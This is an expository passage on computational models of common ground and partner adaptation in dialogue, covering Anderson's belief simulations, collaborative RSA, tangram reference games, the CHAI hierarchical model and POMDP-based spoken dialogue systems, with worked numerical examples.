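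The copies can then diverge. Suppose that A starts 85% sure of Nancy, with 5% on each of the others, and that B has no idea. A says "humanity" and B says "outdoors". B's copy now gives Nancy 0.37, as in the table, but A's gives her 0.43. A is already nearly sure of Nancy and so assumes that B meant her, even though "outdoors" fits Katie too.

This is how Ana's estimate of what she shares with Ben can differ from his. It also looks like a flaw, because the update lets Ana's own opinion affect her estimate of what Ben has publicly committed to. Her opinion is a reasonable guide to who the person is, but a poor guide to Ben's commitments. Anderson's speaker also updates her copy of the common ground as soon as she has spoken, without waiting for any sign that the listener heard, so the model has nothing like Clark and Schaefer's acceptance phase.

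In a third version, the listener's private beliefs also change, but the speaker's do not, since she has learned nothing new. If A is sure of Nancy and B is undecided, B's beliefs change more than A's. If A is sure of Nancy and B is sure of Katie, both become less certain and eventually give the two women equal probability.

The learning rates can also differ. Anderson gives a sceptical listener a rate of 0.05, and suggests a lower rate for private beliefs than for the common ground to represent somebody who lets a claim stand while privately doubting it. This resembles Stalnaker's distinction between accepting and believing. The rate can also depend on entropy, so that people learn more from each remark when they are less certain.

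### What to say next

Step 4, in which the speaker draws a world from her own beliefs, caused most of the trouble in the simulations. In one run, A was sure of Nancy and B's beliefs were uniform, so B was equally likely to draw any world. B drew Katie and announced that the person studied a science. A said "humanity" again, and B said "science" again. If they went on like this forever with a learning rate of 0.2, the probability that the person studied a humanity would swing between 0.56 and 0.44. Contradictions are useful when two people disagree, but B had no opinion and was only repeating a random guess.

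Anderson's fix is a confidence threshold. The speaker considers only worlds she thinks are likely enough. If there are none, she produces a null utterance, which changes nothing. B then produces a null utterance on every turn, and A's belief in Nancy reaches the common ground. Entropy-based learning rates also help, because A hardly updates when an undecided partner speaks.

In another run, the dialogue became redundant. B believed it was Katie, while A thought it could be either Katie or Nancy, with Katie slightly more likely. Samples from A's beliefs were mostly Katie, so A kept describing her long after the common ground favoured her, and B never heard about Nancy.

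To prevent this, Anderson has the speaker compare her beliefs with the common ground and favour the world where her belief exceeds it most. If A assigns probability 0.5 to Katie and 0.4 to Nancy, and the common ground is uniform (0.25 each), the gaps are 0.25 and 0.15, so A is more likely to talk about Katie. After A has said "science" and B has said "outdoors", the common ground assigns 0.37 to Katie and 0.23 to Nancy. The gaps are now 0.13 and 0.17, so A is more likely to talk about Nancy. The Multiple Perspectives theory requires this kind of comparison.

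This rule alone makes undecided speakers worse. If B's beliefs are uniform, the only worlds with a positive gap are the ones A has just argued against, so B would contradict A on purpose instead of by chance. The rule therefore also needs the threshold. Even with both, the plotted run contains a strange turn that Anderson doesn't explain, in which A says the person likes being indoors, although neither Katie nor Nancy does.

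The system has been tested only in simulations, each a single run of four or six turns, and Anderson did not compare it with what people say. The participants can only make assertions, so B can pass but can't ask a question. Anderson also thinks the speaker has the wrong goal. She tries to describe one world, when he thinks she should choose remarks that lower the entropy of the common ground. That would favour useful remarks, but entropy measures only how settled the common ground is, so two people who firmly agreed on the wrong person would score as well as two who firmly agreed on the right one.

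### How people spread information over turns

A speaker who expects another turn need not say everything at once. Khani, Goodman and Liang (2018), in *Planning, Inference and Pragmatics in Sequential Language Games*, studied this with a game called InfoJigsaw. Two players see the same coloured shapes, each with a letter and a digit, but one player sees only the letters and the other only the digits. They take turns sending messages of one or two words until one of them clicks on the shape with the right combination.

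In one game, the goal is B2. There is a circle at the top (C2), a square in the middle (B3) and another circle at the bottom (B2).

- The letter player sees a B on the square and on the bottom circle. She says "square", knowing that she can try the circle next.
- The digit player infers that the square probably has a B. But he can see that its digit is 3, so he says "circle".
- The letter player infers that there is a circle with a 2, and that the square does not have one, because he would have clicked on it. She clicks on the bottom circle, which is right.

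Khani and colleagues' model has a part for each kind of reasoning in this game. The planning part looks ahead two moves and weighs the reward for finding the goal against a penalty for each move. The inference part uses everything the partner has said so far to estimate what he can see. The pragmatics part models what a sensible partner would have done if he had seen something else, as in RSA.

They collected 1,680 games from 168 pairs of online workers and tested the model on the 1,259 that used only common words. For each move, they ranked all the possible moves by the model's probability and recorded the rank of the move the human made. A lower rank means a better prediction.

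| Version of the model | Average rank, all moves | Average rank, from the third move on |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 17.1 | 10.4 |
| No pragmatics (takes messages literally) | 19.3 | 10.8 |
| Less planning (looks one move ahead) | 17.2 | 11.6 |
| Less memory (uses only the last message) | 16.9 | 13.1 |

Reasoning about the partner's choice of words helped most overall. The shortsighted version did worse because it tried to say as much as possible at once, whereas people shared their information bit by bit. Memory hurt slightly across all the games but clearly helped in the later moves. The games averaged about three moves, including the final click, so most ended before a record of the conversation became useful. Khani and colleagues suggest that inference adds noise when there is little to remember.

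This is better evidence about people than anything in Anderson's simulations. But it comes from a game with two-word messages, and a rank of 17 is still far from predicting what somebody will say.

### Collaborative RSA

Estienne, Ben Zenou and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Rational Speech Act*, bring this kind of game back into the RSA equations. Each participant has a private meaning, m_A or m_B, which is what that person knows and the other doesn't. They also have a shared target y, the answer they are trying to reach together. In a medical consultation, for example, the patient's private meaning is a set of symptoms and the target is the diagnosis. Both participants know the joint prior P(m_A, m_B, y), which gives the probability of every combination of private meanings and target.

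The model has no separate common ground distribution. Each participant instead works out a belief about the other's private meaning from everything the other has said:

belief in m ∝ P(m | own meaning) × S(u₁ | m, history) × S(u₂ | m, history) × …

Here u₁, u₂ and so on are the partner's past utterances, and each S is the probability that a speaker who knew m would have made that utterance at that point. This is Bayes' rule, with no learning rate. Each factor depends on everything said before it, so the model need not treat a repeated remark as independent evidence. How accurately it discounts the repeat depends on how well S describes the way people repeat themselves.

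Estienne and colleagues' version of the game uses a row of cards, each with a letter (A or B) and a number (1 or 2). One player sees the letters and the other the numbers, and they have to find the card marked A1. On each turn, a player can only name a position. As a simplified example, suppose there are three cards and that the number player names a random position where he sees a 1, or any position if he sees none. The letter player's belief about what he sees changes like this:

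| What the number player sees | Before he speaks | After "position 2" | After "position 2" again |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1 at position 2 only | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.58 |
| A 1 at position 2 and at one other | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.29 |
| Three 1s | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.06 |
| No 1s | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.06 |
| At least one 1, but not at position 2 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |

If he had seen a 1 somewhere else, he would probably have mentioned it by now, so his repeating himself makes it more likely that the only 1 is in position 2.

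The speaker uses her belief to choose what to say. For each possible utterance, she averages over what her partner might know and what the answer might be, and she prefers utterances that would lead him to give the right answer a high probability. The listener does the reverse, and the two calculations alternate until their results stop changing. Estienne and colleagues derive this procedure from a single quantity that it maximises at each turn. The idea comes from *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy, 2020), which showed that ordinary RSA reasoning also maximises such a quantity, a trade-off between keeping the speaker's word choice varied and making her words useful to the listener.

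Over 500 simulated rounds, with α at 2.5, the model identified the right card more often than every rival and gave it a higher probability. The rivals included a version that modeled private meanings but ignored the conversation history, and one that interpreted words literally. Estienne and colleagues also added a hand-written rule that players should not return to a position they have dropped. The rule made no difference to the full model but helped the version without conversation history as the rounds went on. The full model seems to account already for what the rule adds.

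One sample round has six cards, with the A1 at position 5. The letter player says "position 1", the number player says "position 5", and the letter player, who can see an A there, also says "position 5". Two people would probably stop here. The programs have no way to end the game, so the number player repeats "position 5" and the letter player says "position 2". Estienne and colleagues attribute the last remark to chance, since utterances are drawn at random from the speaker's distribution. InfoJigsaw players could end the game by clicking, so they had to decide when they knew enough.

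The players in the sample round are also copies of the same program, so each bases its belief on an exactly correct assumption about how its partner chooses words. Ana can't be sure that her assumptions about Ben are correct. The 500 rounds therefore show that the equations work when both sides follow them, which is a much easier test than predicting or helping a person.

### Doctors and patients

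Estienne and colleagues also applied the model to MDDial, a dataset of template-generated conversations between a doctor and a patient. They used a small language model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, to compute the probabilities for a literal speaker, then applied the RSA and collaborative equations to those probabilities. The published results cover 1,878 conversations.

| Model | Perplexity of the speakers' words | Correct diagnoses |
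|---|---|---|
| Collaborative RSA | 15.362 | 8.5% |
| Ordinary RSA | 15.395 | 8.5% |
| Language model alone | 60.835 | 7.9% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the words that were actually used, so lower is better. Nearly all the improvement comes from ordinary RSA. Tracking the partner's private knowledge over the conversation, the new part, lowers perplexity by 0.2% and leaves the diagnoses unchanged. Estienne and colleagues attribute this to the doctor's belief about the patient's symptoms staying close to uniform throughout, which makes the two models almost the same. They suggest that tracking might help more with a stronger language model, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

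The results had looked much better in a July 2025 preprint, in which Estienne and colleagues used 65 conversations and a different measure, the entropy of the speaker's words. The entropy was 8.18 for the collaborative model, 14.27 for ordinary RSA and 18.00 for the language model alone. The published version uses a larger sample and drops this measure, so it is the better guide.

Even with a better language model, the equations require lists of everything a speaker might say at each turn and everything each person might privately know. Estienne and colleagues admit that there is no systematic way to draw up the second list. In the medical test, they gave the doctor just one possible private meaning, reasoning that a doctor's training is always the same. In the model, private knowledge also stays fixed for the whole conversation. If Ben turned the box over halfway through the call and read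 the label, the model would still give full weight to everything he said while he was lost.

### Asking instead of working it out

The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of cards. By Estienne and colleagues' formula, the work in each round of reasoning is proportional to the product of the number of private meanings on each side, the number of possible answers and the number of possible utterances. With six cards, that is 64 × 64 × 7 × 6, or about 172,000 steps. With twelve cards, it is about 2.6 billion. Ordinary RSA avoids most of this work because it has only one set of meanings, and modellers usually stop its recursion after one or two levels.

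People have a few seconds to reply. *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning* (2020) argues that they are unlikely to do exhaustive Bayesian reasoning every time they speak, and proposes that speakers learn from practice to produce the phrases they would have chosen by such reasoning. Other researchers think listeners consider only a few of the possible interpretations.

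Listeners can also resolve ambiguity by asking. In the last section's example with coloured shapes, a listener who hears "blue" and reasons about the speaker's alternatives ends up 60% sure of the blue square. A listener who takes the word literally can't choose between the square and the circle, but he can ask "the square or the circle?" and be certain two turns later. Asking also takes very little thought. With 20 objects and 50 possible phrases, reasoning about alternatives can mean considering 1,000 combinations of phrase and object, while a literal listener checks one phrase against 20 objects and asks if more than one fits.

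Van Arkel, Woensdregt and colleagues (2020) seem to have made the first systematic comparison of the two strategies, in *A simple repair mechanism can alleviate computational demands of pragmatic reasoning*. They simulated agents that reason about each other and agents that simply signal trouble and let the speaker resolve it, then compared their success, computation and conversation length. The agents with the simple repair mechanism were more efficient because they did less computation, though their conversations were longer. The result depended heavily on how the repair mechanism worked, so other kinds of question may not work as well.

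Whether the trade is worthwhile for people depends on how much effort the extra turns take, and there is evidence that they take little. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) recorded informal conversation in 12 languages and found that fixing a problem took, on average, no more talk than the utterance that caused it. *Interactive repair and the foundations of language* (Dingemanse and Enfield, 2024) describes repair as a system that enables collective computation. On this view, Ben does not have to work out alone what Ana meant, because he can ask her.

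Repair can't replace all of the reasoning, though. Ben has to notice the problem, and if he is confident that the square box is the bridge, he will restart it without asking. He also has to decide whether a question is worth the trouble, which is the threshold problem again. According to *Act or Clarify?* (2026), researchers have barely studied when and why people choose to ask. Ana still has to interpret his question, since "which one?" and "what's a bridge?" call for different answers. Neither Anderson's speakers nor Estienne and colleagues' card players can ask such a question, because every utterance available to them is a claim about the answer.

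## Learning a partner's use of words

The models so far allow Ana and Ben to be unsure about facts and about what they share, but nearly always treat word meanings as fixed. Suppose Ana stops saying "the flat grey box by the window" and calls the bridge "the pancake" instead. Whether Ben finds it depends on what he thinks the word means. After a few calls it may be their ordinary name for the box, though nobody else would understand it. Ana then has to estimate how Ben uses the word and how likely other people are to use it the same way.

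### Repeated reference games

Psychologists use repeated reference games, in which two people refer to the same objects again and again, to study how such names develop. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs seated eight pairs of students with an opaque screen between partners and gave each student the same 12 cards. The cards showed tangrams, odd black figures made by rearranging seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to put her cards in the same order as his. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time.

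One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round he called it "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. Only 2% of the figures ended up in the wrong place.

In the first round, descriptions also got shorter by 4.6 words with each position, partly because fewer figures were left to confuse with the right one. In the sixth round, they got shorter by only 0.4 words per position, although the number of remaining figures fell just as fast. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that people had come to rely on the descriptions they had already agreed on, though the sixth-round descriptions, at eight words, also had less room to shrink.

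Partners can keep using an agreed name after they no longer need it. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, describe an experiment by Brennan and Clark in which people called an object "the shoe" when it was the only shoe in view and switched to "the pennyloafer" when it appeared among other shoes. Once the other shoes had gone, many speakers kept the longer name, though "the shoe" would have been enough. Brennan and Clark call this a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement to see an object in a particular way. Without such a pact, names vary widely. They found that people in two different conversations had only a 10% chance of choosing the same term for the same common object.

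Metzing and Brennan (2003), in *When conceptual pacts are broken*, contrast pacts with precedent, a simpler explanation of why speakers repeat a name. A speaker who repeats a name just because she associates it with the object should use it with anybody, while a speaker who has made a pact should use it only with the person she made it with.

### A change of partner

In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) had the director do six rounds with one matcher and six more with another. The second matcher had spent the first six rounds in one of four places, with eight groups of students for each.

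| Where the second matcher had been | Words per figure, last round with first matcher | Words per figure, first round with second matcher |
|---|---|---|
| At the director's table, listening silently | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| In another room, seeing the director's cards and hearing everything by video | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| In the same room, able to hear but not to see the cards | 9.8 | 45.5 |
| In another room, doing something else | 8.2 | 30.4 |

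Directors with a new matcher went back to long descriptions, which is hard to explain by precedent alone. Practice helped a little, since these descriptions were shorter than the 40.7 words they had needed in their first round, but from the second round onwards they were hardly quicker than before.

The first two rows are harder to explain. The directors knew that both kinds of matcher had seen and heard the same things, yet they took 70 seconds to arrange the figures with the person from their own table and 128 seconds with the person who had watched by video. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark suggest that directors were more confident that someone sitting with them had been following. The video viewers were students at a different university from everyone else, but their groups had been about as fast as the others in the first six rounds.

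### Beliefs about one person and about everyone

If every name belonged to one pair, people would have to start from scratch with each stranger, and no language could get going. Hawkins and colleagues' model, CHAI (Continual Hierarchical Adaptation through Inference), therefore gives each person beliefs at two levels. Θ stands for how people in the community use words in general, and φₖ stands for the lexicon of one partner k, meaning what each word refers to for that person. Each partner's lexicon is a draw from the community's distribution. If Dₖ is the record of exchanges with partner k, Bayes' rule gives

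P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) × P(φₖ | Θ) × P(Θ)

The first term on the right is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that lexicon would have said and done what the partner did. The other two are the prior, which favours the meanings that most people use. To get beliefs about the partner, the model sums over everything the community might be like:

P(φₖ | Dₖ) = ∫ P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) dΘ

To get beliefs about the community, it takes the records D of all partners so far and sums over their possible lexicons φ:

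P(Θ | D) = ∫ P(φ, Θ | D) dφ

As an invented example, let Θ be the share of people with these three boxes who would take "the pancake" to mean the bridge. Ana has no idea what the share is, so she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She tries the word on Ben without explaining it, and he picks up the bridge. He does so on every later call too, until she is practically certain about him. Under these assumptions, the probability that the next person will understand the word is

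(people who have understood it + 1) / (people tried + 2)

The table compares this with two simpler models. In one, Ana has a single lexicon for everybody. In the other, she has a separate lexicon for each person and learns nothing about one person from talking to another.

| Probability that the word means the bridge to | One shared lexicon | Separate lexicons | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, before she tries it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
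| Carla, after Ben has understood | Nearly 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Dev, after Ben and Carla have understood | Nearly 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Eva, after all three have understood | Nearly 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

A hundred more calls with Ben would not raise the 0.67, because they would tell Ana only about Ben.

Ana's experience with people in general also affects her conclusions about each person. Suppose that people pick the bridge nine times in ten if they use the word for the bridge and one time in ten if they don't, and that Eva picks the wrong box. If Eva were the first person Ana had tried, Ana's estimate of the probability that Eva shares her meaning would fall from 0.50 to 0.10. After three people who understood, it falls from 0.80 to 0.31, so Ana might reasonably try the word once more. A second mistake would lower it to 0.05. Once Ana is sure that Eva uses the word differently, she should expect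 a fifth person to understand it with probability 0.67, but she has no reason to be less confident that she and Ben agree on it.

How much Ana learns about other people from one partner depends on how alike she expects people to be. If she thinks that nearly everyone or nearly no one will understand the word as she does, Ben's understanding it could raise her estimate for Carla to 0.92. If she is confident that people are evenly split, her estimate might rise only to 0.52. In CHAI, a parameter λ controls this expectation. Hawkins and colleagues set it to 2 without measuring what people expect. That value corresponds to the flat prior in the example if neither meaning is favored at the start.

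CHAI's speakers also infer a partner's lexicon as if it had existed all along, although the partner is learning from them at the same time. If Ana had explained "the pancake" to Ben, Carla and Dev, their success would show that people can learn the name, but Eva, who had never heard it, would probably still not understand it.

Partners do change, though, so the model gives recent exchanges more weight. In most of the simulations the weight falls by a fifth with each step into the past, and an exchange five steps back counts a third as much as the latest one. (Hawkins and colleagues print the weight as a number multiplying each likelihood, where it would cancel out. It has to be an exponent to have any effect.)

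### Why descriptions get shorter

CHAI's speaker is an RSA speaker who averages over the lexicons her partner might have:

S(u | o) ∝ exp(α × ∫ P(φₖ) × U(u, o, φₖ) dφₖ)

U(u, o, φₖ) = (1 − w) × log L₀(o | u, φₖ) − w × cost(u)

Here o is the object the speaker means, u is what she says, and w is the weight she gives to the effort of speaking. The logarithm penalizes leading the listener to the wrong object much more than leaving him undecided, so an unsure speaker says more.

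Suppose Ana could call the bridge "the pancake", "the coaster" or both, and has to distinguish it from only one other box. Each name takes one unit of effort. If a name means the other box to Ben, he gives the bridge a probability of 0.01. If the two names mean different boxes to him, in CHAI he ignores the combination, so his probability for the bridge stays at 0.5. With w at 0.24, as in Hawkins and colleagues' simulations, the utilities are as follows.

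| Probability that each name means the bridge to Ben | One name | Both names |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −1.81 | −1.45 |
| 0.90 | −0.59 | −0.61 |

When Ana is 55% sure of each name, a single name misleads Ben 45% of the time. Using both misleads him only when he has both wrong, which happens 20% of the time, so the longer phrase is worth the effort. Once she is 90% sure of each name, the second one helps too little to justify the extra effort, and she drops it.

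Hawkins and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs who began with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. Descriptions averaged about 1.5 words at first and fell to about 1. The speaker shortens her descriptions because she learns from the listener's choices that the words work. Hawkins and colleagues cite two older findings that fit this account. Krauss and Weinheimer found that speakers kept using long descriptions when the feedback showed that the listener was making mistakes. Hupet and Chantraine asked people to describe the same objects repeatedly for an imagined later partner, and their descriptions got no shorter. Two rival explanations have trouble accounting for the shortening. If people only copied each other's wording, they could settle on a long description as easily as a short one. If success made them repeat whatever they had said, they would repeat the long one.

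The simulation can't predict which words will stay in use, because its words are interchangeable. People's choices are less random. Carroll found that in Krauss and Weinheimer's transcripts, the final name had been prominent in the early descriptions three-quarters of the time, often as the main noun.

The calculation also quickly becomes unmanageable as words and objects are added. If each word picks out one object, two words and two objects allow four possible lexicons, but ten words and ten objects allow ten billion. Hawkins and colleagues suggest neural networks as an approximation. The starting weights represent the community's usage, and a few steps of further training adapt them to one partner.

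### Four players and three partners

The two-level model differs most clearly from the simpler ones when people change partners several times. In an earlier version of the work, *Generalizing meanings from partners to populations*, Hawkins, Goodman and colleagues (2020) simulated a listener who met a new speaker every four trials. All the speakers used the same word for the same object. The listener chose correctly half the time at first and learned quickly, but fell back almost to that level with the second speaker. With the fourth speaker, the listener started at about 75% correct.

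In the main simulation, four players formed a network and each talked to the other three in turn, for eight trials per partner. Hawkins and colleagues ran it for all three models over a wide range of parameter settings. With one shared lexicon, speakers did not return to longer descriptions for a new partner. With separate lexicons, their descriptions returned to the original length with every new partner. Only the two-level model consistently produced descriptions that grew longer again for a new partner and first descriptions that gradually became shorter from one partner to the next.

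They then ran the game with 92 people online, in 23 networks of four. Each pair typed messages about four tangrams for 16 trials, swapping roles after every four trials, and learned after each trial whether the listener had chosen correctly. A coloured avatar reminded each player who their partner was. The percentages in the table were converted from Hawkins and colleagues' regression estimates, assuming they used natural logarithms.

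| Comparison | Description length | Odds that the listener chose correctly | Simpler model that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each further round with the same partner | 17% shorter | Doubled | Neither |
| First round with a new partner, compared with the last round before | 54% longer | Fell to about a fifth | One shared lexicon |
| First round with each further partner, compared with the first round with the previous one | 18% shorter | 1.8 times as high | Separate lexicons |

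The changes in length are all very unlikely to be due to chance. The drop in accuracy when partners changed only just reached significance.

Hawkins and colleagues also checked whether the words spread. They counted two speakers as aligned on a figure if their descriptions shared at least one content word. People who were not currently playing together became more aligned as the game went on, while alignment within pairs stayed high. In the simulation with one shared lexicon, but not in the experiment, alignment within pairs fell from 99% to 85% after the first change of partner, because the simulated players kept using their old partner's words.

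These results rule out one shared lexicon fairly convincingly, but separate lexicons could still explain them if people also get better at describing tangrams with practice. That would shorten the first description for each new partner without any belief about the community. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark found that directors used 10 fewer words with a second, completely new matcher, and they attribute this to practice. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge this alternative. Their best reply is that descriptions became similar within each network but differed between networks, which practice alone would not produce. The measure of alignment is loose, though, since "skater" and "the skater with a leg up" count as a full match.

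### Names that suit the situation

People also choose how specific a name should be. In CHAI, listeners expect speakers to be informative, so if a speaker uses a word to distinguish a light blue square from a dark blue one, the word probably doesn't mean "blue square". Hawkins and colleagues tested this with 127 pairs of people, who talked about eight objects using 16 invented words such as "niwa". Some pairs always had to distinguish an object from a very similar one, and others never did.

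Pairs who needed the fine distinctions used 8.3 different words per round on average and most commonly ended with one word for each object. Pairs who didn't need them used 5.5 and most commonly ended with four words that covered two objects each. The simulated pairs differed in the same way but learned the fine distinctions faster than people did. On this account, Ana and Ben would not develop separate names for two identical boxes unless they often had to tell them apart.

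### Ordinary memory

A speaker may use one name with Ben and another with Carla without consulting a model of either of them. In *Conversational Common Ground and Memory Processes in Language Production*, Horton and Gerrig (2005) argue that effects of common ground arise from ordinary memory. When Ana hears Ben's voice, she remembers earlier calls with him, and "the pancake" comes to mind without her having to work out what he knows.

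They separate commonality assessment, in which a speaker judges whether she shares something with her listener, from message formation, in which she decides how to put it. Either can go wrong. If a woman says on the phone that "Jessica's going to help" and her friend asks "Who is Jessica?", she misjudged what they share. If he asks "Which Jessica do you mean?", she was right that he knows Jessica but chose too short a name.

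Horton and Gerrig argue against Clark and Marshall's idea that people keep a reference diary, a mental log of events and who was present. If Beth told four friends that she was quitting her job, keeping such a diary would require each of the five to check that all the others had heard and understood, and to store the result. Horton and Gerrig think it more likely that people remember whatever struck them, such as her friend Alan's look of shock. If nothing linked another friend, Claire, to the news, a speaker may later forget that she was there and tell her again. Horton and Gerrig's account therefore covers people's mistakes as well as their successes, whereas CHAI gives no particular reason to expect such a lapse.

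Horton later found direct evidence of this kind of link, according to a University of Edinburgh course page on common ground. Participants first did a word task in which, for example, one partner gave them the cue for "banjo" and another the cue for "robin". Later, they named a picture of a banjo faster if the partner who had given that cue was in the room. That partner's presence also sped up the naming of instruments in general. People can show this effect just by associating a person with a word, without any belief about what that person knows.

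### Evidence that could separate the accounts

In an ordinary reference game, accounts based on memory and accounts based on inference about the partner make much the same predictions, because the partners who share a name for an object with Ana are also the ones who remind her of that name. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the mind might use memories tied to particular partners to carry out the inference that CHAI describes. The two accounts conflict only where their predictions differ, and the experiments above were not designed to find those cases.

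One test would hold the number of uses constant and vary the number of people. Ana could say "the pancake" 48 times to Ben, or 16 times each to Ben, Carla and Dev. If all that matters is how easily the word comes to mind, she should use it with a stranger about equally often in both cases. In the worked example, the two-level model gives the stranger a 0.67 chance of understanding it after Ben alone and 0.80 after all three. A memory theorist could reply that a word learned with three people is easier to recall with a fourth, so finding that Ana uses it more after three partners would be suggestive at best.

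A sharper test would give the speaker new information about her listener. The director could be told that her new matcher, whom she has never met, has just scored full marks on a quiz about her names for the figures. If she reasons about what the matcher knows, she should use the short names at once, although nothing about this person can remind her of them. The reverse test would put Ben in the room while she talks to a stranger. Reasoning about the stranger gives her no grounds for saying "the pancake", but Ben's presence might bring it to mind anyway, as the banjo result suggests. She might also do both, relying on memory when she is in a hurry and on inference when she has time. Horton and Gerrig (2005) write in *Cognition* that how well speakers suit their words to a listener depends on which memories they can retrieve in the time conversation allows.

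If people with memory impairments failed to benefit from common ground, that would not show whether ordinary memory or a partner model is responsible. According to the Edinburgh page, they should fail if ordinary memory is responsible, but a partner model has to be stored somewhere too, so failure would fit both accounts. Success would be more informative, since memories of particular occasions could not easily explain how someone who cannot recall the earlier conversation still uses the right name with the right partner.

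Researchers have also argued about how quickly a partner affects interpretation, assuming that reasoning about a partner is slow and must come late. *Partner-specific adaptation in dialogue* reports new analyses of Metzing and Brennan's experiment showing that a partner's effects need not come late. This counts against theories in which people first interpret words without regard to who is speaking. It doesn't favour either account here, because a familiar voice could bring back a name as quickly as a stored belief about the partner could.

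## Tracking what one user knows as it changes

Suppose Ana keeps helping Ben with his network every few weeks for a year. They may call the bridge "the pancake" all that time, but what he knows will change. He may learn what a bridge does, forget how to log in to the router, and buy a device that Ana has never seen. Her estimate of what he knows has to change both because she gets new evidence and because his knowledge changes between calls. Engineers who built telephone information services and tutoring programs had the same problem and handled it with the same calculation.

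### Uncertainty about Ben and Ben's own uncertainty

"User uncertainty" can mean a system's uncertainty about what the user knows or wants, or the user's own uncertainty about the subject. Suppose there are only two boxes that Ben might think is the bridge, a flat one and a square one. He may have told Ana that he can't choose between them. Or he may sound sure, but she can't tell which box he has in mind and thinks the two equally likely. In both cases, if she says "restart the bridge", she should estimate a 0.5 chance that he restarts the flat box.

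| | Entropy of Ana's belief about Ben | Entropy of Ben's belief about the boxes | What Ana should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben says he can't choose | 0 bits | 1 bit | Tell him |
| Ben sounds sure, but Ana can't tell of which box | 1 bit | 0 bits | Ask him |

If the model stores only the 0.5, Ana has no reason to treat the two cases differently. To represent both kinds of uncertainty, the hidden state has to be Ben's own probability, q, that the flat box is the bridge, and Ana's belief has to be a distribution over q. When he says he can't choose, she puts all her probability on q = 0.5. When he sounds sure, she puts half on q = 1 and half on q = 0. She can also be, say, 70% sure that he is undecided. Stone and Lascarides' model, in which the partner's state of mind is a set of probabilities, has this form.

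### Predict, then correct

Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, give the standard way to update a belief about something that changes. Their single equation is easier to read as two steps:

1. Predict: b⁻(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)
2. Correct: b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × b⁻(s′)

Here s and s′ are the user's hidden states before and after the turn, a is the system's last action, and o is what the system observed next. The prediction step uses the transition model to compute the probability of each new state, summing over every state the user might have been in, weighted by the old belief b. The correction step reweights the result by the likelihood of the new evidence, as in Bayes' rule. Ana did both when she used her earlier 0.67 to predict 0.70 for the next instruction, then raised it to 0.82 on hearing "uh-huh".

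Because the transition model includes the action a, explaining and asking can have different effects. If Ana explains what a bridge is, Ben's state may change even if he says nothing. If she asks him which box is the bridge, his knowledge should stay much the same, and her belief about it changes only when he answers.

The transition model also determines how much evidence from earlier calls counts. If Ben's state never changed, the prediction step would do nothing, and the filter would apply Bayes' rule repeatedly. If his state on each call were independent of his state on the last, the prediction step would discard everything Ana had learned about him.

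### Systems that track what a caller wants

Horvitz and Paek (2001), in *Harnessing Models of Users’ Goals to Mediate Clarification Dialog*, used a filter of this kind in DeepListener, a program that interpreted people's spoken replies to a calendar assistant's offers of help. It sorted replies into five classes: acceptance ("sure"), refusal ("nope"), reflection ("hmmm"), an unrecognised sound, and silence.

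The reflection class represents the user's own uncertainty. DeepListener can be fairly sure that the user hasn't made up her mind, which is different from being unsure whether it heard a yes. After too many failed attempts, the program stops to discuss what is going wrong, but it doesn't count turns in which the user is probably just thinking as failures.

In one session, the user sat about four feet from a laptop's built-in microphone in a room with noisy fans. She murmured "ummm" and then said "okay". The recogniser's confidence was low, so DeepListener asked her to repeat what she had said. She said "yes", and the recogniser's confidence was low again, but the two weak pieces of evidence together were enough for DeepListener to go ahead.

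Designers supplied the likelihoods, such as how often a real "yes" produces a low-confidence result, and the utilities of 25 combinations of action and situation. If they overestimate the recogniser's accuracy, two misheard replies could trigger an unwanted action, and the filter cannot detect the error. Horvitz and Paek were still testing whether DeepListener did better than a plain speech interface.

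DeepListener picks the action with the best expected result at each turn. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the planning method that DeVault and Stone describe, instead looks for the strategy that collects the most reward over the whole conversation. Jason Williams and Steve Young set out this approach for spoken dialogue in 2007. In Young and colleagues' review, which Williams co-wrote, the hidden state has three parts: the user's goal, what he has just said, and the history of the conversation. The update then needs four models:

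- an observation model, for how the recogniser mishears
- a user model, for what somebody with a given goal would say next
- a goal model, for whether he has changed his mind
- a history model, for what has happened so far

Suppose a caller wants a bus from Fifth Avenue, and the recogniser returns three possible street names, each with a score. In the table, these scores are likelihoods, and all three streets start out equally likely.

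| | Forbes | Fifth | Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores when he first says it | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Scores when he repeats it | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Belief, if his goal can't change | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Belief, if he changes his mind one time in ten | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.25 |

A system that used only the top guess from each attempt would have chosen "Forbes" and then "Ford". The belief state favours "Fifth", although "Fifth" was never the top guess. Allowing for the user to change their mind gives slightly more weight to the latest attempt.

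Real systems can't do this sum exactly, because the possible states, actions and observations can each number more than ten billion. They keep only the most likely possibilities or treat parts of the goal as nearly independent. One such system, the Hidden Information State model, also assumes that the user's goal normally stays the same. That is reasonable for a two-minute call, but it removes the part of the transition model most needed to track one user over a year.

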